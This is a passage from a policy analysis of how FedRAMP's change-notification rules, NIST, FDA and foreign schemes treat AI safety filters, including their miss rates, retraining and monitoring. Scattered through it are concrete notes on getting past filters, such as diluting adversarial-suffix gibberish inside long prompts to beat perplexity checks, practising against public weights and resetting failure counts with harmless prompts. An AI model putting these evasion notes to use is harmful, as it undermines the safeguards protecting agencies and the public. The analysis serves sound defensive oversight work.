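5. Any other significant change is "adaptive".

| Category | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | No notice | No notice |
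| Adaptive | No notice | Notice within 10 business days, including any new risks |
| Transformative | Initial plans at least 30 business days ahead, and final plans at least 10 | Notice within 5 business days of finishing, and again within 5 of completing verification; updated user documentation within 30 |
| Class change | New assessment and certification | Not covered by these rules |

The notices go to FedRAMP and to every agency that uses the service. A filter update will rarely change the certification class, but if a provider plans a downgrade, FedRAMP recommends 120 days' notice.

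Davis Wright Tremaine describes the earlier requirement as 30 days' notice of any significant change. Agencies now get longer notice of transformative changes, 30 business days or about six weeks, but they normally cannot refuse them. FedRAMP can require a provider under a corrective action plan to get approval for changes in advance.

Under the current sequence of questions, a provider that classifies a change as routine never reaches the question about substantive risks. Under the April 2025 draft, providers instead had to choose the most serious category likely to apply. FedRAMP defines "regularly" as repeated at set intervals under a documented plan, so a provider that adjusts its threshold every Monday has a better claim to the exemption than one that adjusts it once in two years.

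Providers classify their own changes. In its draft guidance of May 2025, FedRAMP made them "solely responsible" for this and expected their decisions to be reasonable, defensible and documented. The final rules require providers to keep auditable records of how they evaluated each change and to show those records to FedRAMP on request. The April draft would have made the records available to agencies as well.

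### The AI examples

The rules give two examples that involve AI. Adding models to an approved AI service is an adaptive change if it does not expose federal customer data to new services. Adding an AI capability that affects that data in a different way is a transformative change. FedRAMP's examples of this are integrating a new third-party service and training on federal customer data. OpenAI's addition of GPT-5.6 to its certified service would fit the adaptive example if agencies' prompts were not sent to any new services.

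Both examples depend on what happens to agency data, not on how the model behaves, so a new model that answers weapons questions the old one refused could still count as an adaptive change. Neither example mentions safety filters. FedRAMP's closest example to a filter update is "updating security service or endpoint signatures", which it lists as a routine change. Signatures are the descriptions that antivirus and similar software use to recognize known threats.

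### Six changes to a filter

The table applies the rules to six changes a provider might make. FedRAMP has not ruled on any of them, and it warned in its draft guidance against using the examples there as a checklist.

| Change | Best reading | Another defensible reading |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Adaptive, if it is a one-off | Routine if part of scheduled tuning; transformative if misses rise sharply |
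| Weekly retraining on new attacks | Routine | Adaptive, because retraining can undo earlier detections |
| New category of blocked content | Adaptive | Transformative, if it stops work that agencies rely on |
| New filter architecture | Adaptive | Transformative, if prompts go to a new outside company |
| New model behind the same filter | Adaptive | Transformative, if the model does something new with agency data |
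| Emergency fix | Same category as without the emergency, but notice can follow | Ordinary notice, if there was no real emergency |

These readings assume that the filter affects security or privacy. A provider could argue that a change to its weapons filter usually affects neither. If that is correct, the change is not significant, and the provider does not have to give notice even if it switches the filter off.

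Raising the injection filter's threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 takes a minute and, in the benefits example, doubles its miss rate. FedRAMP's examples of routine changes include tuning "performance configurations", but this probably refers to speed and capacity. Updating firewall rules, another of its examples, is a closer comparison because firewall rules also determine what gets through. But routine changes must recur regularly, so a one-off threshold change should be classed as at least adaptive.

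The change could reasonably be called transformative, because FedRAMP's definition of that term concerns risk, and a doubled miss rate could well affect an agency's earlier decision to connect the assistant to case files. FedRAMP's tips for recognizing a transformative change mostly concern effort, such as planning, budgets and new documentation, and editing one number is trivial by that standard. But FedRAMP requires providers to follow its definitions precisely, so the risk should matter more than the effort. Few providers are likely to adopt this reading, since they would have to wait six weeks to edit a configuration file.

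Adding a new category of blocked content is also a one-off change. Suppose the provider starts blocking detailed questions about growing pathogens. FedRAMP describes adaptive changes as "typically transparent to customers", meaning customers hardly notice them. Most agencies wouldn't notice this one, but a laboratory might find that the assistant no longer summarizes the laboratory's own files. That arguably reduces the availability of information, which is a security matter, and it changes how the customer uses the service, which FedRAMP associates with transformative changes. In its draft guidance, FedRAMP recognized that a change can be transformative for one service and not for another, but it did not discuss changes that affect one customer much more than the rest.

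### Is retraining like a signature update?

The best argument for treating weekly retraining as routine is that, like a signature update, it teaches the software to recognize new attacks. It also follows a schedule, may be entirely automatic and fixes a known weakness. FedRAMP's examples of routine changes include replacing a bad component with "a better version of the exact same thing", which fairly describes the same classifier with newer weights. NIST's catalogue of security safeguards already includes spam filters that learn from how users mark messages.

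The analogy is weaker on the technical side. A new signature usually describes one threat and leaves the software's other decisions unchanged, while retraining can change any of the filter's decisions. Suppose the benefits filter misses 30 of 200 attacks, and after retraining it catches 20 of those but misses 10 that it used to block. The miss rate falls from 15 to 10 percent despite the 10 new misses. The false alarm rate could also stay at 1 percent while the filter starts refusing a different group of claimants.

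FedRAMP's tests for a routine update include "no breaking changes", and this test probably determines whether a filter update is routine or adaptive. In software, a breaking change stops something that used to work. If the provider checks each new version against earlier attacks and ordinary prompts, and releases it only if the filter's decisions mostly stay the same, the update is better classed as routine. Without such checks, the provider has little basis for claiming that nothing broke and should treat the update as adaptive.

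The source of the training examples can also change an update's category. Agencies' prompts are federal customer data, and FedRAMP lists training on that data as an example of a transformative change. A provider that starts retraining its filter on attacks found in agency traffic should therefore give notice 30 business days before the first run. The later weekly runs could then count as routine. If the provider uses only attacks that its own testers wrote, the source of the examples does not make the update transformative.

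Even well-tested updates can gradually make a filter worse. If each weekly retraining raised the miss rate by 0.3 percentage points, the rate would rise from 15 to about 31 percent in a year, though no single update would look significant. Under the rules, providers classify each change separately and don't have to add up a series of small ones.

### New filters, new models and emergencies

Changing the filter's architecture most resembles FedRAMP's adaptive example of replacing a component, such as a scanning tool, with an equivalent one. The new filter does the same job, though the provider will have to revise some procedures and verify that it works. The change becomes transformative if the provider switches from its own classifier to one that another company runs. Agency prompts then go to a new third-party service, and because the filter reads all of them, that service handles "a significant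 portion of information", a phrase from another of FedRAMP's transformative examples. The certified provider still has to send the notice.

Replacing the model behind an unchanged filter is close to FedRAMP's AI example of an adaptive change, but that example refers to "adding" models. The difference matters because an agency can ignore an added model but can't keep using one the provider has removed. Replacement may also change the filter's error rates, as Shire and Kim found for filters that read the model's internal activations. The change is still adaptive on most readings, but the provider has to describe new risks only if it has identified any. A provider that never reruns the filter's tests with the new model may truthfully report none. If the new model can also send emails or open files for the first time, that is a new capability, and the transformative example fits better.

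In an emergency or incident, a provider may make any significant change, including a transformative one, without first following the notification rules. It must still follow its relevant procedures and notify everyone concerned. Afterward, it must supply all the usual materials and complete an appropriate assessment. FedRAMP does not define "emergency", but a working attack on claimants' files would count as an incident.

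Routine and adaptive changes never need advance notice, so the exception to the notification rules matters only for transformative changes. Suppose a class C provider has four days to deal with the attack that hides instructions in a table, and the quickest solution is to send every document through another company's filter. The ordinary rules would require six weeks' notice, but the exception lets the provider make the change immediately. If the provider only lowers its own threshold from 0.80 to 0.50, the change is probably adaptive, and the provider has 10 business days to report it. In the benefits example, lowering the threshold would multiply false alarms by five, so agencies would probably see the increase before the notice arrived.

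### Slow notice or silent updates?

Advance notice weakens security by delaying fixes. If a new disguise lets 10 more attacks a week past the benefits filter, a six-week wait would allow 60 more. The notice could also help attackers if it leaked, because it must identify any related vulnerability that the change is meant to fix. Agencies would also struggle to keep up with frequent notices. An agency with 40 cloud services that each retrained a filter weekly would receive about 2,000 a year. FedRAMP says providers "should not" send formal notices of routine changes.

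When a filter changes without notice, a caseworker's standard wording may work on Friday and produce a refusal on Monday, and the agency will not know whether the filter, the model or the wording is responsible. The filter may also have become more permissive without the agency knowing. FedRAMP requires providers to list transformative changes in their quarterly reports to agencies, but not adaptive or routine ones. Agencies receive a separate notice of each adaptive change, and providers must keep these notices available for 12 months.

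The case for speed is much stronger when a change makes the filter stricter against known attacks than when it makes it more permissive. A provider rarely needs to loosen the filter overnight, except perhaps when false alarms have made the service unusable. FedRAMP's categories do not distinguish between stricter and more permissive changes, but GSA's contract clause does, since its seven-day notice is for changes that weaken guardrails. Applying this distinction requires testing, because a retrained filter can become stricter about some attacks and more permissive about others.

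The April 2025 draft recommended two safeguards that would have helped, but neither is in the final rules. Providers would have automatically opted agencies out of transformative changes where possible, and would have delayed or reversed a change if the added risk exceeded a documented limit. The draft also required an assessor to agree before any transformative change, whereas the final rules only recommend an assessor's review, and only when a security decision needs human validation. Agencies could also do what some medical device regulators do and review the plan for a series of updates once, instead of reviewing each update.

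### Error rates before and after

No FedRAMP rule requires a provider to disclose a filter's error rates before and after a change. A significant change notice must contain ten items, including the reason for the change, its effect on customers, the plan for verifying it and a copy of the business or security impact analysis. If that analysis contains miss rates, agencies will see them, but FedRAMP does not specify what the analysis must measure. After a transformative change, the provider must also supply the security assessment report if there is one. Providers send no notice of routine changes, so agencies may learn nothing about the effect of weekly retraining.

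A 20x provider may well have the figures. The indicators in FedRAMP's *Change Management* (2026) call for providers to log and monitor every change and to automate testing throughout deployment. An assessor could therefore find out when someone raised the threshold, even if no agency was notified. But the indicators do not require the tests to measure misses, and class A providers have to address only the logging indicator.

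Providers may add extra information to a notice, so an agency could ask for the results of running the old and new filters on the same labelled prompts. It should ask for both miss rates and the number of decisions that changed in each direction. In the retraining example, the miss rate fell from 15 to 10 percent, but the new filter let through ten attacks that the old one had blocked. The agency would see those ten attacks only in the separate counts.

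## How do other certification schemes treat components with known error rates?

FedRAMP has no rule on how often a safety filter may fail, but other US government schemes have approved fallible components for years. NIST sets rules for biometric login and for the hardware that produces random numbers for encryption. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical software that learns from new data. These schemes address error rates explicitly, but they rely on conditions a safety filter may not meet.

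### Biometric login

A phone that recognizes its owner's face makes much the same kind of decision as a safety filter. It scores how closely a new image resembles a stored one and unlocks if the score is above a threshold. It can make two kinds of error: accepting an impostor (a false match), which corresponds to a filter's miss, and rejecting the owner (a false non-match), which corresponds to a false alarm.

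For logins to government services, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), also known as SP 800-63B-4, set the following limits:

| What NIST limits | Limit | Force |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | 1 in 10,000 or better, for every demographic group | Must |
| False non-match rate | Under 5% | Should |
| Share of spoofing attacks that succeed | Under 7% | Should |
| Consecutive failures before each new try has a 30-second delay | 5, or 10 with adequate spoof detection | Must |
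| Consecutive failures before biometric login shuts off | 50, or 100 with spoof detection | Must |

NIST is much stricter about false matches than false non-matches, because an owner who is wrongly rejected can try again or log in another way. The benefits assistant's filter has the opposite balance, with a miss rate far higher than its false alarm rate. NIST can be strict partly because the technology is good. The previous limit on false matches was 1 in 1,000, and Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* attributes the tighter limit to better products.

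The false match limit applies to each group separately, including groups defined by sex and skin tone where these affect performance, so a good average can't make up for a bad result in one group. The threshold must also be the same for everyone.

Demonstrating such a low rate takes relatively few volunteers. A test needs about 30,000 comparisons without a false match to support a rate below 1 in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence, and 250 volunteers make 31,125 different pairs. The pairs overlap, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would. Nobody has to label them, because the tester already knows that every pair is two different people. NIST refers testers to an international standard and does not specify a confidence level itself, although Biometrics Security iTC (2023), a technical group, asked it to.

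NIST does not test biometric products. A login service can test a sensor itself or rely on someone else's tests. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, certifies biometric components using laboratory tests. The Kantara Initiative certifies whole login services against NIST's guidelines and has published criteria for the new edition, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. NIST's biometric section has no rule on when to retest after an update to the matching software, but it allows a system to adjust a person's stored template as their appearance changes, within a time limit.

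The false match rate measures how often a system accepts impostors who simply present their own face or finger. Spoofing tests cover impostors who try to fool the system, for example with a photograph or a mask. NIST's limit for successful spoofs is 7 percent, which is 700 times looser than its limit for false matches. If a spoof worked 7 percent of the time and attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 52 percent chance of succeeding within ten tries. NIST had proposed a limit of 15 percent in a draft. Meier, commenting for the face recognition company FaceTec, urged NIST to require zero. No finite test could demonstrate a rate of zero, since even 1,000 failed spoofs would support only the claim that the rate is below 0.3 percent.

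NIST does not allow a biometric to be used alone. The user must also have a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key that holds a cryptographic key, so an attacker with a convincing mask would still need the victim's device. Two of NIST's reasons are that the false match rate does not account for active impersonation and that biometric comparison is "probabilistic, whereas the other authentication factors are deterministic". Safety filters pose the same problem, which NIST handles for biometrics by requiring a deterministic safeguard alongside the probabilistic one.

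### Random number sources

An encryption key is secret only if attackers can't guess it, so computers need a source of unpredictable numbers. Many use a physical process, such as electrical noise, and convert it into digital samples. The measure of unpredictability is min-entropy:

H = −log₂(probability of the most likely value)

If the most likely value comes up a quarter of the time, each sample has 2 bits of min-entropy.

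NIST published its rules for entropy sources, SP 800-90B, in January 2018. *SP 800-90B in Depth and Revision* (Sönmez Turan, 2023) discusses NIST's plans to update them. An accredited laboratory tests each source, and government validation programs review the results. The laboratory needs at least 1,000,000 samples. It also needs 1,000 samples from each of 1,000 restarts, because a source may look random in one long run but produce similar sequences every time it starts.

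The source is then assigned the lowest of several entropy estimates, including the developer's own. Validation fails if the restart data give less than half the initial estimate, but no single minimum applies to every source. Engineers can still use a source with a low estimate by collecting more samples. At 2 bits per sample, for example, a 256-bit key needs at least 128 samples. For a safety filter, the equivalent would be a certificate that stated the measured miss rate and left each agency to decide whether it was low enough.

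Once the source is in use, health tests check its samples continuously. The developer first chooses an acceptable probability of a false alarm, α, and then calculates the cut-off. The simplest approved test, the repetition count test, raises an alarm when the same value appears C times in a row:

C = 1 + ⌈−log₂(α) / H⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With α = 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and H = 2, the cut-off is 1 + 20/2 = 11. The first sample can be anything, and each of the next ten has at most a one in four chance of matching it. A healthy source therefore produces eleven identical samples in a row with probability at most (1/4)¹⁰ = 2⁻²⁰.

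NIST recommends a false alarm probability, α, between 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻⁴⁰ and allows lower values. A source producing a million samples a second could raise a false alarm about once a second at 2⁻²⁰ (roughly one in a million) and about every 13 days at 2⁻⁴⁰.

Making false alarms rarer also makes real failures slower to detect. Suppose a source with 8 bits per sample degrades to 4 bits. With α = 2⁻⁴⁰, the cut-off is 6, and NIST estimates that the test would need about a million samples to detect the problem. With α = 2⁻²⁰, the cut-off is 4, and about 4,000 samples would be enough. Kelsey (2023), in a talk on these tests, described a false alarm as a reliability problem and a silent failure as a security problem, and warned that a test with extremely rare false alarms can't detect much. Hill (2024) similarly concluded in *The SP 800-90B Approved Health Tests and Their Cutoffs* that NIST's standard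 cut-offs make the tests weak for most designs, although developers may choose better ones.

NIST acknowledges that the repetition count test detects only catastrophic failures. A second approved test is meant to detect subtler failures by counting how often a value recurs within a fixed number of samples. For a source with 2 bits of entropy per sample, the most likely value should appear about 128 times in 512 samples, and the test raises an alarm at 177.

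If the failure persists, the source must stop producing output. It may already have released some weak numbers, because the test takes time to detect a failure. The developer must also link the test data to the hardware and software versions and document the conditions, such as temperature and voltage, under which the source works. The validated figure therefore applies to a particular version under particular operating conditions.

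### Medical software that learns

A manufacturer generally needs FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for software that improves through retraining. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application.

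FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. Suppose a company sells software that assesses photographs of skin lesions and wants to support more phone cameras over time. The parts would cover:

- the description of modifications: which changes the company intends to make, and how the software should perform after them
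- the modification protocol: how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, and what results a version must achieve before release
- the impact assessment: the benefits and risks of these changes, and how the company will limit the risks

FDA replaced this guidance on 18 August 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP Streamlining FDA Approval for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). The current edition (FDA, 2025) keeps the same three parts.

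The manufacturer does the testing. The 2024 edition recommends test data that was not used in training and generally comes from different sites. FDA sets no accuracy figure for all devices, since an acceptable error rate for a skin lesion tool may be unacceptable for one that adjusts a ventilator. The manufacturer proposes its own criteria, but FDA has to accept them before any update, so the manufacturer can't choose a limit after seeing the results. This requirement also distinguishes the plan from FedRAMP's Security Decision Record, in which a provider can describe a filter's purpose vaguely.

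A plan can cover software that retrains itself. If the manufacturer releases a new version that failed the agreed tests, FDA would generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and could seize it or seek an injunction. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application.

FDA can require the manufacturer to notify the agency or others if the device does not function as intended under the plan, but there is no continuous test like the ones in a random number source. FDA also recommends that manufacturers use labels to inform users that updates may change the software's performance, and that they update those labels with a summary of current performance.

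Medical device law keeps a series of small performance losses from lowering the standard for the next product. Manufacturers can often get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the law requires the new device to be compared with the version FDA reviewed, not one changed later under the plan. FedRAMP has no similar rule for filters, so a provider may compare each retrained version only with the one before it.

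### Where the comparison with filters breaks down

NIST requires a random number source to be stationary, meaning that the probabilities of its outputs don't change over time. It also requires the developer to protect the source from adversaries as far as possible. A safety filter can't meet these conditions, because its inputs keep changing and it has to process what attackers send. A test that assumed stable inputs could miss a shift in the filter's performance.

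Biometric populations are more stable than the inputs to AI safety filters, because people's faces and fingerprints change slowly. The correct answers are also clearer, since two photographs either show the same person or don't, while specialists may disagree about whether a filter should block a question about pathogens.

The inputs to medical software can change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner, but they don't change to avoid detection. If skin lesion software misses 1 percent of cancers, the errors fall on whichever patients happen to have hard cases, whereas attackers can deliberately search for the inputs that an AI safety filter misses.

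Spoofing tests are the closest comparison, since they involve people who are trying to cause an error. But testers can only try the kinds of attack they know about. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) records that deepfake video was added to the spoofing tests later, so a product certified before then could have passed without being tested against deepfakes.

Spoofing a login is harder than attacking a filter. The spoofer needs a likeness of a particular victim and that victim's device, and must succeed before reaching the attempt limit. Someone attacking a filter can practise on their own account, or on their own computer if the filter's weights are public, and reuse what works.

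NIST has a category, "restricted authenticators", for safeguards that attackers gradually weaken. An organization that accepts one must understand and accept the risk, acknowledge that it will probably grow, offer users an alternative and plan for a replacement. The only current example is a login code sent over the telephone network, and no biometric is included. This category suits filters better than a one-time test does, because the approval accounts for their expected decline.

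### What would work for a filter

A numerical limit such as "misses under 7 percent" would work for a filter if it came with a specified set of attacks, because the miss rate depends heavily on how requests are worded. NIST's requirement that every demographic group meet the limit would be especially useful. If a filter had to meet its limit in every language the agency serves, a good result in English could not make up for a bad one in Arabic. Such a requirement is not standard even in biometrics, since the FIDO Alliance makes its evaluation of demographic differences optional.

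Attempt limits would protect filters less than they protect logins. A service could slow down or suspend an account after several blocked prompts, which would make it harder for an attacker to find a prompt that works by trial and error. But NIST's login limit counts consecutive failures, and an attacker could reset that count by sending a harmless prompt, so a filter's limit would have to count all blocked prompts over some period. A chemist whose legitimate questions often trigger false alarms could then lose access. The limit would not stop hidden instructions, because they arrive in documents that an innocent user opens.

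Run-time checks for random number sources transfer to filters in a limited form. A repeated value is visible in a source's output, but a filter's miss looks exactly like a correct pass. The provider can still check whether a filter has stopped working. The benefits filter normally blocks 268 of 10,000 prompts, or 2.68 percent. If prompts are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is 0.9732ⁿ, which falls to about one in a million at n = 510. A run of 510 passes, about eight and a half hours of average traffic, would therefore be a good reason to raise an alarm.

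The same check would be almost useless for detecting a performance shift. If the filter's miss rate rose from 15 to 40 percent, it would still block 218 prompts a week, most of them harmless, so a run of 510 passes would take nearly seven years to appear on average. Detecting the shift sooner requires labelled prompts, which are too scarce to use false alarm probabilities as low as NIST's. With a 5 percent chance of a false warning, a weekly test of 390 harmful prompts will usually detect a doubling of the miss rate from 2 to 4 percent. With a one-in-a-million chance, the test would need 25 misses to give a warning, and would detect the doubling only 1.5 percent of the time. Choosing a false alarm rate and calculating the cut-off from it is still a sound method for filters, but the rate has to be much higher than NIST's.

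Declared change limits are probably the easiest feature to copy. A provider could commit in advance to retraining weekly, staying within a maximum miss rate for each kind of attack and a maximum false alarm rate, and comparing each update with the version its assessor tested. Any update outside those limits would need a new review. The test attacks would have to change as attackers' methods did, so the provider would also need to specify in advance how it will collect new ones.

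Providers have little to gain by declaring limits under FedRAMP. A medical device manufacturer accepts limits because it would otherwise need FDA's permission for each significant change, but FedRAMP already gives providers most of the freedom to make such changes without asking for limits in return. An agency would have to ask for limits in a contract, or FedRAMP would have to offer something in exchange, such as fewer notices. Some current proposals for AI borrow from these schemes in similar ways.

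NIST's rule that a biometric must be used with a physical authenticator, such as a phone, also works well for the injection filter. A deterministic limit on what the assistant can open or send serves the same purpose as the phone.

The weapons filter has no such safeguard paired with it, because the text itself is harmful. The model's training to refuse is a second safeguard, but it is also probabilistic, and Karne's results suggest that it overlaps heavily with the filter. An agency could add a deterministic check by restricting the service to verified staff with a reason to use it. That might suit a laboratory, but not a public benefits assistant that anyone can use.

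## What adaptations for AI have been written or proposed?

Several governments have started adapting their security rules to AI, mostly through guidance and unfinished drafts. Each adaptation's effect on a safety filter would depend on whether it limits errors, what evidence it calls for, how it treats updates, and whether it is mandatory.

### NIST's control overlays

A control overlay is a set of additions and adjustments to the SP 800-53 controls for one kind of system. In August 2025, NIST released a concept paper for a series of AI overlays, announced in *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. The five proposed use cases are generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

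A filter is a predictive system, though the model it guards is often generative. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives classification services as an example of predictive AI. The benefits assistant would therefore need the generative overlay for its model and the predictive overlay for its filter. NIST intends organizations to combine overlays in this way.

The predictive overlay is the furthest along. NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of it for a January workshop and planned to issue a full draft by the end of June 2026 and final versions of the whole series in 2027. No full draft has appeared, and the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October 2026, still has only the outline. NIST builds the overlays by matching controls to the attacks in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In November, NIST (2026) released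 a draft replacement for that taxonomy, with comments open until 18 December.

The outline has two worked examples, software that predicts equipment failures and software that screens job applicants. The second is fairly close to a safety filter, since members of the public submit text, a classifier scores it, and some of them try to manipulate the score. The outline tailors eleven controls:

| Control | In NIST's moderate baseline? | What the outline adds | Use for a filter |
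|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Yes | Minimum access for people, services and models | Limits who can change the threshold |
| CM-2, baseline configuration | Yes | Model settings become part of the recorded configuration | Puts the approved threshold on record |
| CM-4, impact analyses | Yes | The analysis covers model behavior | Calls for a check of error rates before a change |
| RA-5, vulnerability scanning | Yes | Scans at deployment, after significant model changes and at set intervals | Links checks to updates |
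| SA-11(2), threat modeling | No | Developers keep their account of threats current | Brings in new disguises |
| SA-15(1), quality metrics | No | Models should meet set metrics before deployment | Allows a maximum miss rate |
| SA-15(8), reuse of threat information | No | Lessons from earlier systems inform new ones | Spreads knowledge of past misses |
| SC-5(3), denial-of-service detection | No | Activity outside performance limits leads to an alert | Could cover a sudden change in what the filter blocks |
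| SC-7(10), exfiltration | No | Protection against theft of the model and its data | Keeps attackers from practising on a stolen copy |
| SI-3(8), unauthorized commands | No | Input checks look for system commands | Overlaps with the injection filter |
| SI-4(2), automated monitoring | Yes | Tools look for attempts to subvert the model | Detects repeated probing |

The quality metrics in SA-15(1) come closest here to an error threshold. SP 800-53 already requires developers under this enhancement to define metrics at the start of development and provide evidence of meeting them. The outline adds that models "are not expected to be deployed unless they meet" the metrics, and recommends periodic reviews afterwards. If the benefits provider set a maximum miss rate of 10 percent on a specified set of attacks and then measured 15 percent, it should not deploy the filter. The outline also assumes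 that the same metrics apply whether the provider or an outside vendor develops the model, which would help when the company that answers to FedRAMP does not run its own filter.

But the organization chooses the metric and the limit, so it could choose 40 percent, or measure something other than misses. NIST also describes the metrics as benchmarks for resilience against "known attack types", which excludes new ones. And the sentence about deployment is in the discussion that accompanies the control, not in the requirement. An assessor's finding depends on the requirement, so a provider could treat the sentence as guidance but wouldn't be bound by it. The outline adds only a new discussion to ten of the eleven controls, and the other, RA-5, also gets suggested values for how often to scan.

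CM-4 may prove as useful as SA-15(1), because the outline notes that "minor configuration changes could significantly alter model behavior", which describes threshold changes well. A provider that followed this overlay would have reason to include the old and new error rates in the impact analysis that accompanies its significant change notices.

Nearly 50 other controls are candidates for inclusion, among them SI-10 (input validation), SI-15 (output filtering) and SI-17 (fail-safe procedures). SI-15 would matter most, because FedRAMP's baselines omit it. NIST has also asked reviewers to suggest new controls, so someone could still propose one that requires a stated miss rate.

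The overlays are meant to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, so it still seems uncertain whether they apply to the weapons filter. The outline may bring the filter within scope because it starts from attacks on AI systems, and the filter is an AI system. Someone who disguises a request for a nerve agent recipe to fool the filter is attacking a classifier. On that reading, the predictive overlay would cover the filter's resistance to manipulation even if no agency data were at risk. This is an inference, since neither of NIST's worked examples is a filter.

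"Organizations are not required to use" the overlays, according to NIST's answers to common questions, but FedRAMP or an agency's contract could make one mandatory.

NIST also released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. The profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of security outcomes, to organizations that adopt AI (Crowell & Moring, *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, 2026). It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attacks that use AI. A safety filter belongs under the first two because it is both software that needs protection and a defense that might not work. A provider could use the profile to check that it has considered both. The profile would not give an assessor a number to test the filter against, and FedRAMP certifies services against controls or indicators,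 not the Cybersecurity Framework.

### US defense

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued the second version of its guide to tailoring cybersecurity risk management for AI in July 2025 (DoD, 2025). The guide "does not establish AI system performance expectations" and refers readers to a separate toolkit on responsible AI and to rules for particular uses. Each part of the department decides how much risk it will tolerate.

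The guide has stricter requirements for evidence. After developers harden a model against attack, they must test whether its performance is within accepted limits. If administrators then fix faults in the underlying servers or software, the developers should test the model again, in case the fixes affected it. The test results go into the security authorization package, so an authorizing official would see a filter's miss rate if the testers had measured it. The guide also calls for testing in realistic, contested conditions, which for a filter would presumably include people trying to get past it.

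Under the department's "Assess Only" process, a model's security is assessed separately, and the evidence is added to the authorization package of any system that hosts it. A team could therefore assess a filter once and use it in several systems. Reusing the evidence works well for a scan of the filter's code, which gives the same result everywhere, but less well for error rates, because a filter that misses 5 percent of attacks on a logistics assistant may miss far more on a medical one.

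One of the guide's requirements is a poor fit for a filter that will always miss some attacks. If tailoring the controls leaves a cybersecurity risk unmitigated, the system's owners must track and close it through a plan of action and milestones, the kind of repair list that FedRAMP has dropped. The owners can never close the risk from the filter's misses. An official can still justify deploying a system with serious findings that nobody can fix, as long as the justification describes the remaining risk.

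The guide treats FedRAMP approval as enough for cloud services at the lowest defense level, which covers public information. More sensitive unclassified information requires additional defense controls. A defense office that uses a cloud assistant only for public information may therefore learn no more about the assistant's filter than a civilian agency would.

In September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced a five-phase Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which it said would provide continuous monitoring and "real-time cyber defense at operational speed". The construct builds on continuous authorization, for which the department set three conditions in 2022: continuous monitoring of controls, active cyber defense, and an approved process for developing software securely. An official ordinarily reviews the evidence and authorizes a system for a fixed period. A continuous authorization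 instead stays in force as long as the monitoring data remain satisfactory, and developers can release updates without returning for a new decision.

This could suit a filter well because retraining would not have to wait, and the official could learn of a rising miss rate in days if the monitoring included tests with newly labelled attacks. The department's self-assessment questions for AI projects, published by its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), cover whether there is a continuous monitoring plan and whether the team conducts regular "stress tests", but not what result would be good enough.

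In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress required the Department of Defense to adopt a policy on the security and governance of AI and to develop a security framework for AI that contractors supply. Neither requirement sets an error rate for filters.

### Germany and Australia

In 2021, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published a scheme for certifying AI cloud services, the AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4). It supplements C5, BSI's general catalogue for cloud security, and a provider must also meet the C5 criteria. C5 covers subjects such as access, encryption and incident response. AIC4 adds criteria on performance, robustness, reliability, data quality, explainability and bias.

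AIC4 comes closer than FedRAMP to assessing whether a filter works. Under AIC4, the provider must define how well its AI has to perform, test the model against those requirements, try attacks on it, and keep checking it after release. An independent auditor then reports on the provider's measures, either on a given date or over a period of months. The provider of a German version of the benefits assistant could set a 10 percent limit on misses, and the auditor would examine whether the provider had tested the filter against that limit and acted on the result. BSI doesn't set the limit, so two services with very different filters could both satisfy AIC4. AIC4 is voluntary, but German law requires a C5 report for cloud services that process patients' health data.

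Australia's Information Security Manual, which most federal government bodies must apply, names a particular probabilistic filter. A 2024 addition calls for applications built on language models to evaluate the "sentence perplexity" of users' prompts. The aim is to detect adversarial suffixes, which are strings of apparent gibberish that an attacker adds to a harmful request because they make the model more likely to comply. Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text:

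perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum, over the N tokens, of ln P(token | earlier tokens))

If every token in an ordinary prompt has a probability of 1 in 20, its perplexity is 20. Suppose an attacker adds 20 tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of 1 in 5,000, to a 40-token request. The perplexity of the whole prompt rises to about 126, so a filter with a threshold of 100 would block it. But if the attacker puts the same gibberish after 400 ordinary tokens, the perplexity is only about 26, and the prompt would pass the filter. Scoring each sentence separately, as the manual's wording suggests, avoids this dilution.

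The Australian manual does not set a threshold or a tolerable miss rate, so an assessor could confirm that the perplexity check exists without learning what it catches. The check would miss fluent attacks, because a politely worded injection scores no higher on perplexity than other polite text. It might also block claimants who paste in long reference numbers or write in a language the scoring model handles badly. The manual does establish that a filter can be a security control, but it also shows that a control can become outdated quickly when it names one technique.

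### Should a filter get any credit?

All of these adaptations leave open how much an official should rely on a filter. One answer is to certify filters against measured limits, as laboratories do for biometric sensors. The official would receive a statement such as "missed under 10 percent of these attacks, in each of these languages" and decide whether that was good enough. The closest official support is NIST's outline, under which models are expected to meet their metrics before deployment, but each organization chooses its own metrics.

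Another approach is to design the system as if the filter weren't there. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) comes close to this position. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post, NCSC technical director David C argues that SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form, has a reliable fix, but that language models are "inherently confusable". He says designers should therefore focus on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do, and may need to avoid using a language model if they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

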